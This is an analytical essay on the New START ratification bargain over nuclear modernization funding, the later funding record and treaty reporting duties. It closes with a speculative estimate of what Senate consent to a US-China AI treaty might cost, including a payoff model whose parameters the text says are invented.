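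None of these changes succeeded. McCain's attempt to remove the sentence on missile defence from the preamble lost 37 to 59, according to the Council for Livable World's *McCain and Risch New START Amendments Rejected* (2010). Jeanne Shaheen had warned that the amendment "effectively kills the treaty". Enzi disagreed and said governments often go back and forth over treaties. They can, but Lieberman, who voted for the amendment, believed the Russians had asked for the sentence, so they were unlikely to give it up without getting something in return.

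The Senate got around this by leaving the sentence in place and stating that it had no legal force. Christopher Ford, a critic of the treaty, had suggested something similar in July in *Selling "New START"* (2010). He warned that a reservation flatly contradicting the preamble might amount to an amendment, and advised senators to state their own reading of it instead. Similarly, while George LeMieux of Florida proposed writing into the treaty a one-year deadline for talks on tactical weapons, Condition 12 sets the same deadline but binds only the American president to seek the talks.

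Some proposed conditions would have blocked the treaty even though they left its text unchanged. One required Obama to certify that Russia had withdrawn its forces from two breakaway regions of Georgia, and another required him to certify that Russia had taken back missiles delivered to Venezuela. Neither condition is in the final resolution.

### Endorsements and the vote

The Joint Chiefs and seven former commanders of American nuclear forces supported the treaty. General Kevin Chilton, the serving commander, testified that without it Russian forces would face no limits and the United States would have no insight into them, which he called "the worst of both possible worlds". According to the Congressional Record, Levin listed eight former secretaries of state in favour, six of whom had served Republican presidents.

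The directors of the three weapons laboratories became more positive about the budget during the year. In July the head of Los Alamos called the first budget request "a positive first step" and warned that the cost of the two new buildings was uncertain. On 1 December, two weeks after the administration added the $4.1 billion, all three directors wrote to Kerry and Lugar that the proposed budgets would sustain the arsenal "with adequate confidence and acceptable risk". The extra money probably helped produce this assurance, which was more definite than anything their predecessors had said at the 1999 hearing on the test ban.

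James Baker, who was secretary of state when the first START treaty was signed, supported New START but thought its verification looked less rigorous than the first treaty's. Enzi and Charles Grassley of Iowa both cited him when explaining their votes against New START.

In mid-December the Senate voted 66 to 32 to take up the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Update* (2010). It voted 67 to 28 to end debate on 21 December and 71 to 26 to approve the treaty the next day. The four extra votes came from Mike Johanns, a Nebraska Republican who had opposed ending debate, and from three senators who had missed the earlier vote. With 97 senators present, Obama needed seven Republican votes, and he got thirteen. The Russian parliament approved the treaty in January, and it took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's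 *The New START Treaty* (2018).

### Who got the better of the bargain?

One view is that Kyl misjudged his bargaining position. He turned down an offer worth billions, and the White House won without his support, by six votes more than it needed. If he had agreed to support the treaty in November, he could probably have got a stronger condition on funding, because many Republicans would have followed him. A delay would have strengthened his position further, but he could not get one.

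This view assumes that Kyl would have voted yes for the right offer, but he may have been unwilling to do so on any terms. In that case, he lost little by refusing the offer and arguably won without voting yes. The ten-year budget grew from about $70 billion, by Kerry's estimate, to more than $85 billion. Condition 13 was Kyl's own amendment, and condition 11 closely follows another that he had filed. Corker told the Senate that the country would not have had these commitments without the treaty and gave Kyl much of the credit. In the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904* (2010), Corker joked that he could call the treaty the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010".

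Kyl denied that there had been "some kind of negotiation". He said that the weapons complex needed the money with or without a treaty, and that the administration had simply corrected an estimate that was too low. He had a reason to deny making a deal, since a senator who admits to one is expected to keep his side of it. But some administration officials agreed that the money was needed regardless of the treaty. Thomas D'Agostino, who ran the weapons complex under both Bush and Obama, called the spending essential "irrespective of whether or not the START treaty is ratified". Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had been asking Congress for such money for four years.

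If Obama would have spent the money anyway, he gave up as little as Richard Nixon did in 1972, when Nixon promised hawks weapons he already wanted. It is plausible that Obama would have spent much of the $80 billion without the treaty. But the 2009 law and the letter from 41 senators both came before he sent Congress his 2011 budget, so he may have written that budget with the treaty in mind. It is much less plausible that he would have spent the $4.1 billion anyway, because the administration added it after months of pressure from Kyl, just as it needed Republican votes. The $4.1 billion is probably the best minimum estimate of how much extra spending the treaty cost Obama.

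In the theory of the ratification premium, the president makes concessions to an endorser in return for the endorsement. Obama met many of Kyl's demands but won the support of Corker and Alexander instead. He could not easily have withdrawn the money when Kyl refused, because other Republicans were now citing it as a reason for their own votes. Kyl also got more from the treaty than a budget request alone could have given him, because all 58 Democrats and independents voted for a resolution committing the country to fund the weapons complex at or above the plan's levels. Later Congresses still had to provide the money.

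## Were the spending promises kept?

Barack Obama could promise in 2010 only to request money for nuclear weapons work, because Congress decides whether to provide it. Congress appropriates this money one year at a time, and one Congress cannot commit the next. The House must also pass every appropriation, so the senators who won the promise could not secure the money by themselves. The administration wrote in the *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010) that its spending figures were projections, not "fixed in stone", and that it would adjust them as necessary each year.

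Jon Kyl suggested providing several years' money at once for the Los Alamos plutonium facility and the Oak Ridge uranium plant, as he pointed out in the Congressional Record that Congress does for aircraft carriers. Funding them this way would have made the promise firmer, because a later Congress would have had to take money back, which is probably harder than declining to provide it. But the administration thought such funding premature until engineers had finished 90% of the design, and the Senate did not insist on it.

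### Three ways to measure the price

The headline total was between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion for 2011 to 2020. This greatly overstates the treaty's cost, because any president would have spent most of that money maintaining the existing warheads and laboratories.

The $4.1 billion that the administration added in November 2010 for 2012 to 2016 is much easier to connect to the bargaining, but it leaves out anything Obama conceded earlier. His February 2010 budget had already raised the five-year plan for weapons work by $4.4 billion, or $5.4 billion after adjusting for a project that moved to another account. By then, 41 senators had written to him about modernization. Using the adjusted figure, the two increases total about $9.5 billion, though they cover slightly different years.

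The real price is the difference between what the country spent and what it would have spent without a treaty, which nobody can observe. The weapons budget had lost about a fifth of its purchasing power between 2005 and 2010. If Congress would otherwise have kept it at the 2010 level of $6.4 billion without adjusting for inflation, the plan added more than $21 billion. If Congress would have adjusted for inflation, the plan added closer to $15 billion, judging by the Foreign Relations Committee's estimate for the original $80 billion plan. If officials were right that the weapons complex needed the money with or without a treaty, the price could have been close to nothing.

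Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2013), a watchdog group, calculated that Obama's 2014 request was an increase of between 4% and nearly 17%, depending on which 2013 figure it is compared with.

### What Congress provided

The table covers the "weapons activities" account of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains warheads and runs the weapons complex. The years are fiscal years, which begin the previous October. The sums Congress provided before 2015 come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2013 Congressional Budget Request* (2012) and *FY 2015 Congressional Budget Request* (2014). The 2015 figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, the 2016 figure also comes from the Congressional Research Service, and those for the last three years come from Woolf (2019), in *Energy and Water Development Appropriations*.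 The account's coverage changed a little over the period, so the comparison is approximate.

| Fiscal year | November 2010 plan ($ billion) | President's request | Congress provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 2012 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 2013 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 2014 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| 2015 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 2016 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2017 | 8.9–9.0 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 2018 | 9.2–9.3 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
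| 2019 | 9.4–9.6 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Congress initially provided the promised money. In September 2010, before the Senate voted on New START, it passed a stopgap law that froze nearly every government programme at its 2010 level but gave weapons activities the increase Obama had requested (Reif 2010, *New START and Nuclear Modernization*).

Funding then fell behind the plan. From 2011 to 2014, Congress provided about $28.8 billion, about 7% less than the planned $30.9 billion. Obama asked for roughly $0.9 billion less than he had planned, and Congress provided roughly $1.2 billion less than he asked for.

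The main cause was the Budget Control Act, which Congress passed and Obama signed in August 2011 to reduce the deficit. It capped annual spending for ten years and required automatic cuts if Congress could not agree on further savings. Congress did not agree, and the cuts took effect in March 2013, which is why the account received less in 2013 than in 2012.

Weapons work still did better in the budget than nonproliferation, which includes securing nuclear material abroad. In 2014 Congress gave weapons work almost everything Obama had requested but cut his nonproliferation request by 7.1%, according to *The FY 2014 Budget* (MacDonald 2014). For 2015 Obama himself proposed $534 million more for weapons and $399 million less for nonproliferation. More than half of that reduction came from one programme for disposing of surplus plutonium, whose main plant had become far more expensive than expected,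 so the treaty does not account for the whole cut.

Most of the $4.1 billion that Kyl won did not arrive on time. Planned spending for 2012 to 2016 rose from $37.5 billion to $41.6 billion, but Congress provided about $38.8 billion, which covered roughly a third of the increase.

But the account overtook the plan in 2017 and kept growing. From 2011 to 2019 Congress provided about $76.7 billion, slightly more than the plan's total for those nine years. For 2020 the Trump administration requested $12.4 billion, and a House subcommittee recommended $11.7 billion. Even the lower figure would have put the ten-year total more than $2 billion above the plan. Congress eventually kept Obama's promise in cash terms, but the money that came several years late bought less than it would have on schedule.

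### The missing plutonium building

In February 2012 Obama's budget for 2013 included no money to build the plutonium facility and delayed it by at least five years. A year earlier he had certified to the Senate that he intended to speed up the facility's design and request full funding for it. He kept the uranium plant and requested $340 million for it, $180 million more than Congress had provided the year before.

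Kyl told the Senate that the budget "breaks that commitment" (Congressional Record, 2012). He complained that it was $372 million below the plan for one year and would be $4.3 billion below it over five, which was "right back where we started from". He also quoted Robert Gates, the former defence secretary, as saying that the modernization programme had "played a fairly significant role" in the Senate's willingness to approve the treaty. Kyl had denied in December 2010 that there was any negotiation over the money, but in 2012 he spoke of the Senate having to keep "our end of the bargain".

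Michael Turner, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear forces, accused Obama of abandoning key commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Budget Cuts Los Alamos Facility*. Reif, who worked for an arms control group, replied that Turner was ignoring the Budget Control Act, and that the Republican-led House had started cutting funding for weapons activities before the law passed. Congress had also stopped construction of the plutonium facility before Obama did. Obama requested $300 million for the facility for 2012, but Congress provided $200 million and directed that none of it go to construction of the main nuclear building, according to the Congressional Research Service.

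The shortfall from 2013 to 2017 was about $1.9 billion, less than half of what Kyl had predicted. The Energy Department had said that its figures for the later years were only the 2013 request adjusted for inflation, not an estimate of what the programmes needed.

He had a stronger complaint about the building itself. In November 2010 the administration had told senators that both facilities were "required" to maintain the arsenal over the long term. Fifteen months later it said that existing buildings were adequate for the plutonium work. Either officials had overstated the need while seeking votes, or they were now making do with existing buildings because the budget was tight. Rising costs were probably a large part of the reason for the change. The estimate for the facility had gone from $660 million in 2004 to nearly $6 billion.

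More money would not have solved every problem. At Oak Ridge, designers had to raise the roof by 13 feet because essential equipment would not fit, which added more than $500 million to the cost. The warhead programmes slipped too. In November 2010 the administration expected to produce the first refurbished B61 bomb in 2017, but in 2014 it expected to produce it by 2020. John Kerry had warned during the treaty debate that extra funding could not simply speed up such complicated projects, and these delays give his argument some support.

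### What a shortfall required

Condition 9 of the U.S. Senate's *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010) also required the 60-day report on a shortfall if the work needed more money than the plan had estimated. In it, the president had to propose a remedy, reconsider the treaty and explain how the shortfall affected the safety, reliability and performance of American nuclear forces.

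Congress triggered this duty within a year of the vote by cutting the 2012 request by $416 million, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Congress had also put the same requirement into the annual defence law.

The condition obliged the president to reconsider the treaty if funding fell short, but it did not oblige anyone to provide the money. Because he wanted to keep the treaty, he had a reason to request enough. The condition put no pressure on a House majority that cared more about the deficit, or on members who would have been glad to see the treaty end. Kyl said that senators who had voted yes because of the commitments would be "reevaluating their support". They could not take back their votes, but they still had some influence over later budgets. One speaker at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) thought a request about 4% below the plan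 was reasonable under the new law.

### The promise without a price

Condition 11, on modernizing or replacing the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, may have been the largest commitment in the resolution, and the $85 billion did not cover it. The administration had a separate $100 billion estimate for these systems, but much of that was for keeping existing ones in service. The November update included $29.4 billion for a new submarine through 2020. It covered a new bomber only through 2015, and it gave no development cost for a new land-based missile because the Pentagon had not decided what to build.

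The Congressional Budget Office now projects that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025). That is 25% more than the $756 billion it projected two years earlier. (Each estimate covers a later decade, so some of the rise comes from including more expensive years.) Militarnyi's *The USA’s Nuclear Weapons Will Cost Nearly $1 Trillion* reproduces the breakdown:

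| Purpose | 2025–2034 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Operating and sustaining the forces | 357 |
| New delivery systems and their weapons | 309 |
| Facilities and equipment for the weapons laboratories | 72 |
| Command, communications and early warning | 79 |
| Likely cost overruns | 129 |

Even this total leaves out an 81% cost overrun on Sentinel, the new land-based missile, as Landay reported for Reuters. The total is not comparable with the 2010 figures, which covered less, but it shows how little senators knew about the eventual cost when they made replacing all three kinds of delivery system a condition of the treaty.

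### The limits ended and the programmes went on

New START expired on 5 February 2026, fifteen years after it took effect. The United States and Russia had already used the single extension it allowed. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits for another year. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to observe the limits for six months, without inspections or agreed definitions. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Donald Trump turned down Putin's offer, and by December there were still no negotiations on a successor.

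One reading is that doves accepted permanent spending in exchange for a temporary treaty. The resolution did not reduce the spending if the limits lapsed, and Jimmy Carter's larger defence budgets had likewise survived the failure of SALT II. New missiles and factories also last for decades, while the American reductions may be easy to reverse. Lewis and Stein think that the Navy could probably reopen the missile tubes it disabled on its submarines, and that submarines could go to sea with more warheads.

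The treaty may also have weakened opposition to the programmes. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and Jake Garn, a former Republican senator, argued in 2010 that it let Democrats who were not usually enthusiastic about nuclear weapons commit to modernization. They thought rejecting the treaty might result in no modernization at all. If they were right, hawks gained more from the 56 Democratic votes for the resolution than from the $4.1 billion.

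The other reading is that the programmes had enough support of their own. The submarines and missiles were ageing with or without the treaty, so a president would have had to replace them or accept a smaller force. The timing also fits this reading better. Spending was below the plan in the years just after the promises, while Obama was in office, and rose furthest above it under Trump, who had made no such promises to win votes for a treaty. The ten-year plan ended in 2020, more than five years before the treaty did, so "permanently" is not quite right for the money Obama pledged.

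The second reading explains most of the spending since 2017. The first is more convincing for the years just after the vote, when the pledges may have protected weapons work from deeper cuts, and for the open-ended commitment to replace all three delivery systems. But later increases far exceeded the amount Kyl had negotiated. Congress provided $19.3 billion for weapons activities in 2025, and the Trump administration requested $24.9 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Nuclear Weapons Activities*. The requested one-year increase of $5.6 billion is larger, before adjusting for inflation, than the five-year total the Obama administration added in November 2010.

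## Certifications and reports: what happens after the vote

The Senate votes on a treaty once, but many of the conditions it attaches require the president to keep informing senators for as long as the treaty lasts. These duties are a much smaller concession for a president than weapons spending, and they let senators follow a treaty they can no longer reject.

### Three triggers

An information duty can arise before ratification, on a fixed date, or when something goes wrong.

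| Trigger | Who writes the document | Evidence | Who reads it | If it is late or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | The president | Intelligence on what the United States can monitor; the president's own plans | The Senate | The president cannot ratify |
| A fixed date | Usually the State Department | Intelligence, data and inspections under the treaty, talks with the other government | Congressional committees; the public sees an unclassified version | Lateness has no set penalty, and a negative finding usually requires only an explanation |
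| An event, such as cheating | The president, who also decides whether the event has happened | Mostly intelligence | The Senate or its committees | The duty does not begin until the president makes the finding |

The Senate has the most power before ratification. Six of New START's fourteen conditions required the president to certify something before the treaty took effect, and Barack Obama sent the Senate his certifications three days before it did. The treaty could not have taken effect if he had been unable to make one of them. But this power is limited because the president who certifies also wants to ratify, and it ends once the two governments exchange instruments of ratification.

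The yearly duties last longer but involve the president less. New START's Condition 10 required the president to report on Russian compliance by 31 January each year. Obama delegated this to the secretary of state in November 2011, and she passed it to an under secretary the next month, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The department also writes a yearly report covering all arms agreements. It needs the director of national intelligence to agree to that report, and it consults the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (U.S. State Department, 2023). Their involvement probably makes it harder for diplomats to play down a violation for the sake of good relations.

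Duties triggered by an event are the most demanding on paper. Under New START's Condition 1, if Russia violated the treaty in a way that threatened American security, the president had to consult the Senate, urgently seek a meeting with Russia at the highest diplomatic level, and report on whether to stay in the treaty. Condition 4 required an immediate warning to two committees if Russia intended to break out of the limits. Both conditions begin with "If the President determines", so a president can avoid the consequences by declining to make the determination.

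### Certifications that are always possible to sign

Presidents can most easily sign certifications about things they control. Condition 11 required Obama to certify only that he intended to modernize the bombers, missiles and submarines. Condition 12 required him to certify that the United States "will seek to initiate" talks on tactical weapons, which a single invitation to Moscow might satisfy. Condition 14 concerned "the policy of the United States" on missile defence, which the president largely sets. Obama's (2011) *Letter to Senate Leadership on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* and the message printed with it repeated the Senate's language on tactical weapons almost word for word.

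A president can also certify a fact with little risk if the terms are loose enough. Condition 2 required the president to certify every year that American satellites and other technical means, together with the "verification activities provided for" in New START, were "sufficient" for "effective monitoring". It set no numerical standard for either term. The treaty still provided for inspections after Russia stopped allowing them, so a president could arguably have kept signing the certification. By contrast, no president could honestly have signed the one about detecting a single ton of chemical agent, which the Senate removed in 1997.

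Senators learn very little from a certification that officials are certain to make, but a failure to certify might end the treaty. Condition 10 avoided this problem by letting the executive branch either certify that Russia was complying or provide "a detailed discussion" of how it was not. Officials could therefore report noncompliance without breaching the resolution.

The chemical weapons resolution is stricter, requiring the president to certify each year that the Australia Group, the informal forum on chemical exports, remains viable. According to the Arms Control Association, a president who cannot do so must consult the Senate about a resolution of continued adherence to the convention. Senators would then have to consider the treaty again, though this would not by itself take the United States out of it.

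### The promised talks on tactical weapons

The case of tactical nuclear weapons shows how little a carefully worded duty can achieve. In September 2010 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which was handling New START, used a declaration only to urge talks on them. Its report, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), accepted the secretary of state's view that including these weapons in the treaty would have taken much longer. James Schlesinger, the former defence secretary, called ratification a necessary "precursor" to dealing with them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

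In December Republicans tried to write the subject into the treaty. A supporter of the treaty replied that he was "100 percent prepared" to strengthen the resolution instead (Congressional Record, 2010), as long as nobody had to renegotiate with Russia. The result was Condition 12, which set a one-year deadline for seeking talks.

The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate limits on tactical nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). American and Russian officials discussed such limits at several meetings in 2020. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed an agreement covering all Russian nuclear weapons, and Russia wanted to discuss missile defence and outer space as well. Those talks ended when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had deployed tactical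 weapons in Belarus.

Condition 12 may have made the negotiations less likely to succeed, because it also required Obama to certify that American policy was to keep missile defences out of them. That reassured senators who feared a secret deal on missile defences, but it ruled out one of the few things Russia might have accepted in return for cuts.

The U.S. Senate seems to have expected difficulty in reaching an agreement, because the same condition required a yearly report "analyzing the reasons why such an agreement has not yet been concluded". A president could meet this requirement for the life of the treaty without ever negotiating. Susan Collins had wanted Russia's advantage in these weapons resolved before she supported New START, but she voted for it based on a promise to try to resolve it.

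### The yearly report on chemical weapons

The 1997 resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the president to certify every 1 January which of the countries that American intelligence monitors are complying. For each of the others, the president must describe the problem and its military significance, what the United States did about it, and how the accused government responded.

The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2011) discussed very different cases in six countries. It included Denmark because a drug company there had made too much nitrogen mustard, a banned weapons agent, as a step in producing a painkiller for children with cancer. The Danish government had reported this itself and stopped production. The United States had resolved its doubts about China's past weapons programme after years of discussions, though it still had questions about a chemical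 spill at a Chinese factory.

The Iran case was more serious. The State Department could not certify whether Iran had declared all its former weapons plants or kept a secret stockpile. The condition made officials describe what they had done about Iran, which was not much. The only discussions with Iran that they listed took place in 2001 and 2004, on the margins of other meetings, and did not fully resolve anything.

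In its report, the U.S. State Department (2018) certified that Russia and Syria were violating the convention, although the condition requires certification only for countries that are complying and an assessment of the rest. The department cited continuing chemical attacks in Syria and the use of a nerve agent against two people in Britain on 4 March 2018. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, also names Syria and Russia as the main compliance concerns.

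These reports are routinely late. The one for 2010 is dated August 2011, and the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) is dated March. The 2022 and 2024 editions, both titled *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, are dated April. Each report covers a calendar year that ended the day before the deadline, so the department could not have finished on time. The lateness has probably done little harm. In 2018 it helped, because it allowed the report to mention an attack that took place in March.

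Officials were still writing these reports 27 years after the 1997 vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but most of the bargains that won votes for it mattered for only a few weeks.

### Finding Russia in violation

For New START's first decade, the yearly report was mostly favourable. The two countries agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Early in 2022, the State Department still certified that Russia was complying. Schneider (2022) criticised that certification in *Trust Without Verification*, from the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute sceptical of arms control.

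In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites, complaining that its own inspectors could not easily reach American ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. In November it called off a meeting of the commission that the two countries used to settle disputes. On 31 January 2023, the day the report was due, the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance. It found that Russia had committed two violations by refusing inspections and failing to meet. The department added that Russia could quickly correct both, according to The Washington Times (2023).

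Leaders of the Senate's national security committees warned that the violations would affect future arms agreements, DW reported. Three weeks later Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, and Russia gave formal notice on 28 February. The finding didn't bring Russia back into compliance, though it probably had little to do with the suspension. Putin demanded an end to American support for Ukraine and wanted Britain and France brought into arms talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

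After the suspension, the State Department had much less evidence for its reports. The treaty had let American inspectors choose a missile at a Russian base and count its warheads, up to ten times a year. Russia had also declared its totals twice a year. Without the inspections and declarations, the department could no longer give figures for Russian forces. In January 2025 it listed five violations, all concerning inspections, meetings and information. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times.

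The same report contained no determination that the violations threatened American security. Condition 1 applies only if the president makes that determination, so he did not have to consult the Senate or seek an urgent meeting. Condition 2 did describe an inability to monitor Russian compliance as a threat to national security, but that sentence only expressed the Senate's opinion, and American intelligence could still rule out large-scale cheating.

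### Do findings lead to action?

Sceptics of arms control argue that democracies discover violations and then do nothing. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, gives the fullest recent version of this argument. She argues that governments that have promoted a treaty do not want to admit that it is failing, especially if voters might blame them or they would have to spend more on defence, and that the other side learns it can cheat with few consequences. Germany, for example, declared that its battleship Bismarck displaced 35,000 tons when it actually displaced 41,700, and the British official who had helped negotiate the naval treaty was content to rely on German good faith.

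Dodge's best modern example is the INF Treaty. In 2014, after at least a year of private meetings, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, then took two more years to convene the treaty's own commission. The State Department repeated the charge every year until 2018, while Russia expanded the forbidden activity and the United States remained bound by the treaty. On New START, Dodge points out that in 2010 the department had said Russia would be deterred from cheating because the United States could put more warheads on its missiles and bombers. The United States did not add warheads after Russia stopped complying. In 2023, the Heritage Foundation's *The Russians Aren’t Complying With the New START Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* asked the president what he was actually going to do about it.

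A report can give a later government grounds to act. The Obama administration found that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, and the Trump administration withdrew from it in 2019. Trump would have found it harder to justify leaving if his own administration had been the first to make the accusation. In 2023 the Biden administration stopped sending Russia data and notifications under New START, and according to NTI it also denied Russia inspections. It defended withholding the information as a lawful response to Russian violations, so it needed to have established the violations first.

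So Dodge overstates her case if she means that findings of violation have no consequences. But neither response brought Russia back into compliance, and leaving a treaty also frees the violator from its limits. She cites one case in which a violator admitted fault. The Soviet Union conceded in 1989 that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty, which the Reagan administration had declared in 1985. Dodge attributes the admission to political change inside the Soviet Union rather than American pressure. She may be right, but the repeated accusations at least gave the new Soviet leadership a specific violation to admit.

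The United States also had a reason for restraint over New START, because adding warheads beyond the limit would have ended a treaty whose main limits Russia was still roughly observing. In February 2026 Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, told senators that facing China's build-up and "a rapid Russian upload campaign" together would not serve American interests, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Tim Morrison, a former Trump official, told the same hearing that only the threat of "a compelling response" could reliably enforce a treaty. A reporting requirement cannot supply that threat, which depends on what a president is willing to do.

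The reports were most successful at disclosing information. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* credits them with giving Congress regular information on Russian forces and the public a rare view of the subject. They also gave the treaty's critics material to use against it. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) wrote to the secretary of state that Russia had "repeatedly and blatantly violated" New START. The next month FDD (2026), a hawkish research institute, quoted the State Department's findings when it called the treaty increasingly obsolete.

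New START's reporting duties ended when the treaty expired, just as the United States and Russia became free to expand their nuclear forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants Congress to write new duties into the annual defence law, including assessments of how Russia and China would be likely to react if a president decided to exceed the old limits. Congress could pass such a law without a treaty or a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but the House would also have to approve it, and the president would have to sign it unless Congress could override a veto.

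## What Senate consent to an AI treaty would probably cost

As of December 2026, the Senate has no arms control treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) before it. The United States and China have so far agreed only on a few broad principles and on holding talks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

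*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of the dialogue, which are nearly identical. But the American version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version calls it AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty that limited either "super intelligence" or AI.

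The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The commitment would in any case leave both countries free to train whatever AI they liked.

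Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and that Xi called for human control of the technology.

In the Senate, the public calls for something stronger have come from outside Trump's party. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, urged Trump in September to negotiate a treaty with Xi, as Ronald Reagan had with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on developing, testing and using advanced AI. According to IANS's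 *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted technical ways to check compliance, cited the verified nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union, and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development.

Nobody has yet had to bargain for a senator's vote on an AI treaty, so any estimate of what a president would have to concede is an inference, mostly from how senators handled nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

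### Counting votes in the new Senate

From January 2027 the Senate will have 54 Democrats, two independents who caucus with them and 44 Republicans. If all 100 senators vote and all 56 Democrats and independents support a treaty, the president will need 11 Republicans. Each Democrat who defects adds one to that number.

The 56 might not all vote yes. Only 17 of them, less than a third, signed the letter, and some of those signers may be among the four Democrats who are retiring. Those who did not sign may still be persuadable, since the letter concerned one summit rather than a treaty text.

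Finding 11 Republicans looks harder than finding nine did in 2010. Of the 13 who voted for New START, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will still be in the Senate, because Susan Collins of Maine lost her seat in November. Most of the other Republicans have never voted on a major nuclear arms treaty, so they have no past vote to defend or explain.

A united Democratic side could at least protect the treaty from killer amendments. All 44 Republicans would need seven more votes to attach one. Democrats will also control the calendar. Chuck Schumer of New York will be majority leader, after 12 senators voted for Van Hollen instead, according to Lee (2026), in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*. (That was a vote on who should lead the party, so it is poor evidence of support for an AI treaty.)

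Chris Coons of Delaware is set to chair the Foreign Relations Committee and Jack Reed the Armed Services Committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Coons is also the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defence budget. If he keeps that seat, he will influence both the conditions on a treaty and the money that might accompany it.

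### Hawks, doves and people who fear both

In the theory of the ratification premium, people differ only in how much they care about the country's strength relative to a rival. With AI, they also differ in how dangerous they think the technology is, whoever builds it. A senator can worry a lot about China and little about AI, or the reverse, or a lot about both.

The model can be extended to cover this. Let aU and aC be the shares of their resources that the United States and China put into advanced AI. A person's payoff is then

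(1 − aU) + g·aU/(aU + aC) − d·(aU + aC)

The first two parts are the same as before, with AI in place of the military. The new weight, d, is how much the person fears AI development in total. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that both countries start at 0.2, the United States cuts to 0.1, and China either cuts to 0.15 or cheats and stays at 0.2. The values of g and d below are invented.

| Senator | g | d | Gain if China complies | Gain if China cheats |
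|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears AI more than China | 0.8 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.167 |
| Fears China but not AI | 2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.233 |
| Fears both | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.133 |

A senator who mainly fears AI would back the treaty even if China were cheating, so colleagues would learn nothing about China's compliance from that senator's support. Doves had the same problem with earlier arms control treaties, and some of the AI treaty's most committed supporters would probably have it too. A senator who fears only China is a traditional hawk, who needs a side payment to support even a treaty that China will keep.

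The senator who fears both would support the treaty only if China complied, and would ask for nothing in return. With g at 2, this holds for any d between about 0.67 and 2.33. A president would do well to look for such senators before offering deals to others, because their endorsement is believable and requires no deal.

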